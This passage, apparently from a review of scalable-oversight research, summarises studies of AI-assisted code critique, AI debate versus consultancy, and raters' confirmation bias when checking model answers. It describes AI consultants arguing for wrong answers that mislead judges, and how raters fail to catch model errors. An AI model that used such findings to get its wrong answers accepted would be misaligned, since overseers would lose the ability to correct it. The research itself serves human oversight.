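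Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer invented ones, often because they deleted its comments. They seldom added their own, so they contributed mostly by removing false alarms. The combination did better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of k. But the programs were short, and reviewers may find it harder to dismiss a false complaint about a large system.

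Critics may also help with answers that a rater has already approved. CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by that much for 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures exaggerate the benefit if the critic mostly picked out answers that a second rater would have marked down anyway. Some raters may also have accepted invented problems, and the answers had no gold labels to check against.

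### Debate and its usual baseline

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed training AIs through debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each AI is trained to win, which rewards it for exposing the other's false claims. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But a chatbot normally gives its own answer instead of an assigned one, and a competent model's answer is right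 more than half the time.

Early tests of debate used reading-comprehension questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judges had not read the whole text, and the arguments did not help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

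Longer exchanges gave better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultations with a person. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When the debaters and consultants were AIs, judges were about equally accurate in both formats, partly because the models of 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers.

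In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. But more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. Debate may therefore become more useful as models get better at arguing, if both sides improve equally.

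| Experiment with human judges | What the debaters had | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | A text hidden from the judge | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | A text hidden from the judge | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) | Reference sources | 70.1% | 60.0% |
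| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) | Nothing extra | 57.6% | 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Each judge gave a verdict, questioned either one version of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate) over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

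The average for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. The published counts imply that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. If judges kept responding the same way, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would help them more than debate did.

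### What debate adds when nothing is hidden

When judges can't read the text being debated, a debate gives them new evidence. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story meant to abandon her crew. One debater quotes her saying "I'm leaving", and the other quotes the next line, in which she promises to return with fuel. A judge who can trust the quotations learns something decisive without reading the story. A lone consultant could have left out the second line. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

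If the judge has already read everything the debaters have, the debaters can still point out a bad inference but can't supply a missing fact. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate without hidden information does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues relied on a difference in ability instead of giving the debaters hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before non-expert judges. Debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

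The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. People guessing at random would match the debate group's final score about 9% of the time. The two final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its rise could have occurred even if people had just guessed again at random. The experiment is only weak evidence that debate beats consultancy when nothing is hidden.

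Much of debate's benefit may come from hearing both sides, even if the debaters never answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with a consultant for each answer, and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.2% of the time with two consultants and 82.5% with a debate.

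Debate also works only if true arguments are more convincing than false ones, and this may depend on what the judge already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations with AI models in which true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their first answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Raters most need help when they lack that confidence. But these conversations had no opponent to attack the false claims, so they don't test debate directly.

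### When people know what the AI thinks

In most of these experiments, the judge did not know the AI's own opinion. Raters usually do, because they are judging an answer the AI has already given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments (*Confirmation bias*, 2025; also presented at AAAI in January 2026).

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet. They knew the model was usually right, but not that its direct answer was right on exactly three of their four questions. The instructions recommended ways to expose errors, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

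People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its direct answers. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. On average, someone who initially gave the model's answer a 50% probability would end up at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

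Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the 69% among those who did not read the arguments. They did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each person had only one such question. The participants who read the arguments gave less accurate final probabilities overall, because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

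In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, the person ended up right. In 20 of these 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from information in them. Both kinds of case will probably be less common with newer models, which make fewer mistakes and produce fewer contradictions.

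### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Participants in Study 2 had much more time and could use the internet. The 106 participants were freelancers who had done well on a small trial of the task. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

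Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the first question was about the exact meaning of the disputed verb. Participants who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, and the difference was not significant. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a layperson, so better ones might have worked.

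After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right may confirm one minor detail of its argument and treat that as evidence for its conclusion.

The evidence is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't establish it. GPT-4 may have been wrong on questions where online sources are misleading, and people who never saw its answer might have become confident of the same errors. Ten people researched the questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time, but that is too small a group for a firm comparison. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Researchers could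 test for confirmation bias by randomly assigning people to see the model's answer before or after doing their own research.

### Whether bonuses help

In Study 1, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model. The bonus depended on how well they questioned the model, not on their own accuracy. A participant earned it only if another AI, imitating their conversation, raised its accuracy on 72 other questions by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, although one person came very close.

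Study 2 tied pay more closely to accuracy in its second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. The two groups scored 75% and 74%, compared with 72% and 74% in the first wave, which had no such bonus. Recchia and colleagues had also changed the instructions, so the small difference doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. People in the second wave still became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

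The accuracy bonus that Jain and colleagues offered their crowdworkers made no significant difference either. A bonus can make people try harder, but it does not make them better at telling a sound argument from a false one. These participants were already earning reasonable pay for careful work, so a bonus may matter more for raters who earn the same whether they work carefully or guess quickly.

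### How people beat the model in an earlier study

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and co-authors reported that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Participants described cross-examining the model, which suggested that laypeople could find its errors by asking good questions.

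Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern on MMLU, where people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. This suggests that people often used what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

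A person who answers the questions she is certain of and accepts the model's answers on the rest can score higher than the model without detecting a flaw in its arguments. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right. She is certain of 20 answers, all correctly, and the model gets only 10 of those 20 right. Her score is then 20 + 60 = 80. She would have no advantage over a newer model that also answers those 20 correctly.

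The reanalysis can't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. On QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so people's success there needs another explanation. Even so, the original result is no longer good evidence that laypeople can find a model's errors by questioning it.

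### Comparing help with simple deference

These results imply a stricter test than comparing raters with and without help. Help should also beat simple deference, which means accepting every answer the model gives. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right, r the raters' accuracy on those questions, and w their accuracy on the ones it gets wrong. Then

gain over deference = (1 − p) × w − p × (1 − r)

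The first term is what raters gain by correcting the model, and the second is what they lose by rejecting right answers. In Study 1, p was 75%, w was 37.5% (72 out of 192), and the overall score was 71%, so r must have been about 82%. Raters therefore gained about 9 points by correcting the model but lost about 13 by rejecting right answers.

As models improve, it gets harder for raters to do better than they would by accepting every answer. If a model is right 95% of the time and raters still correct 37.5% of its errors, they do worse than that once they reject more than about 2% of its right answers. For the same reason, a debate can make people more accurate and still leave them much less accurate than an AI. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models answered between 84% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, while people scored 57.6% after reading one.

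Raters who always defer to the model can have high overall accuracy without catching any of its errors. Researchers should therefore also report raters' accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. An employer mainly concerned about dangerous errors might choose a form of help for raters that raises this figure even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy.

Few forms of help have worked well both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The quotations without a verdict, described earlier, also helped mainly when the AI was right.

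People are sometimes right more often than they would be if they accepted the AI's answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on Chinese school mathematics with a small model that was right 46.1% of the time. People who criticised its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and those who judged the AI's own critique were right 56.3% of the time. However, it is easy to do better than accepting the answers of a model this weak.

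*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a stronger example, from the review of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked, yet reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided reviewers would have rejected. But they must also have corrected some of the assistant's errors, because always agreeing with it would only have matched its accuracy.
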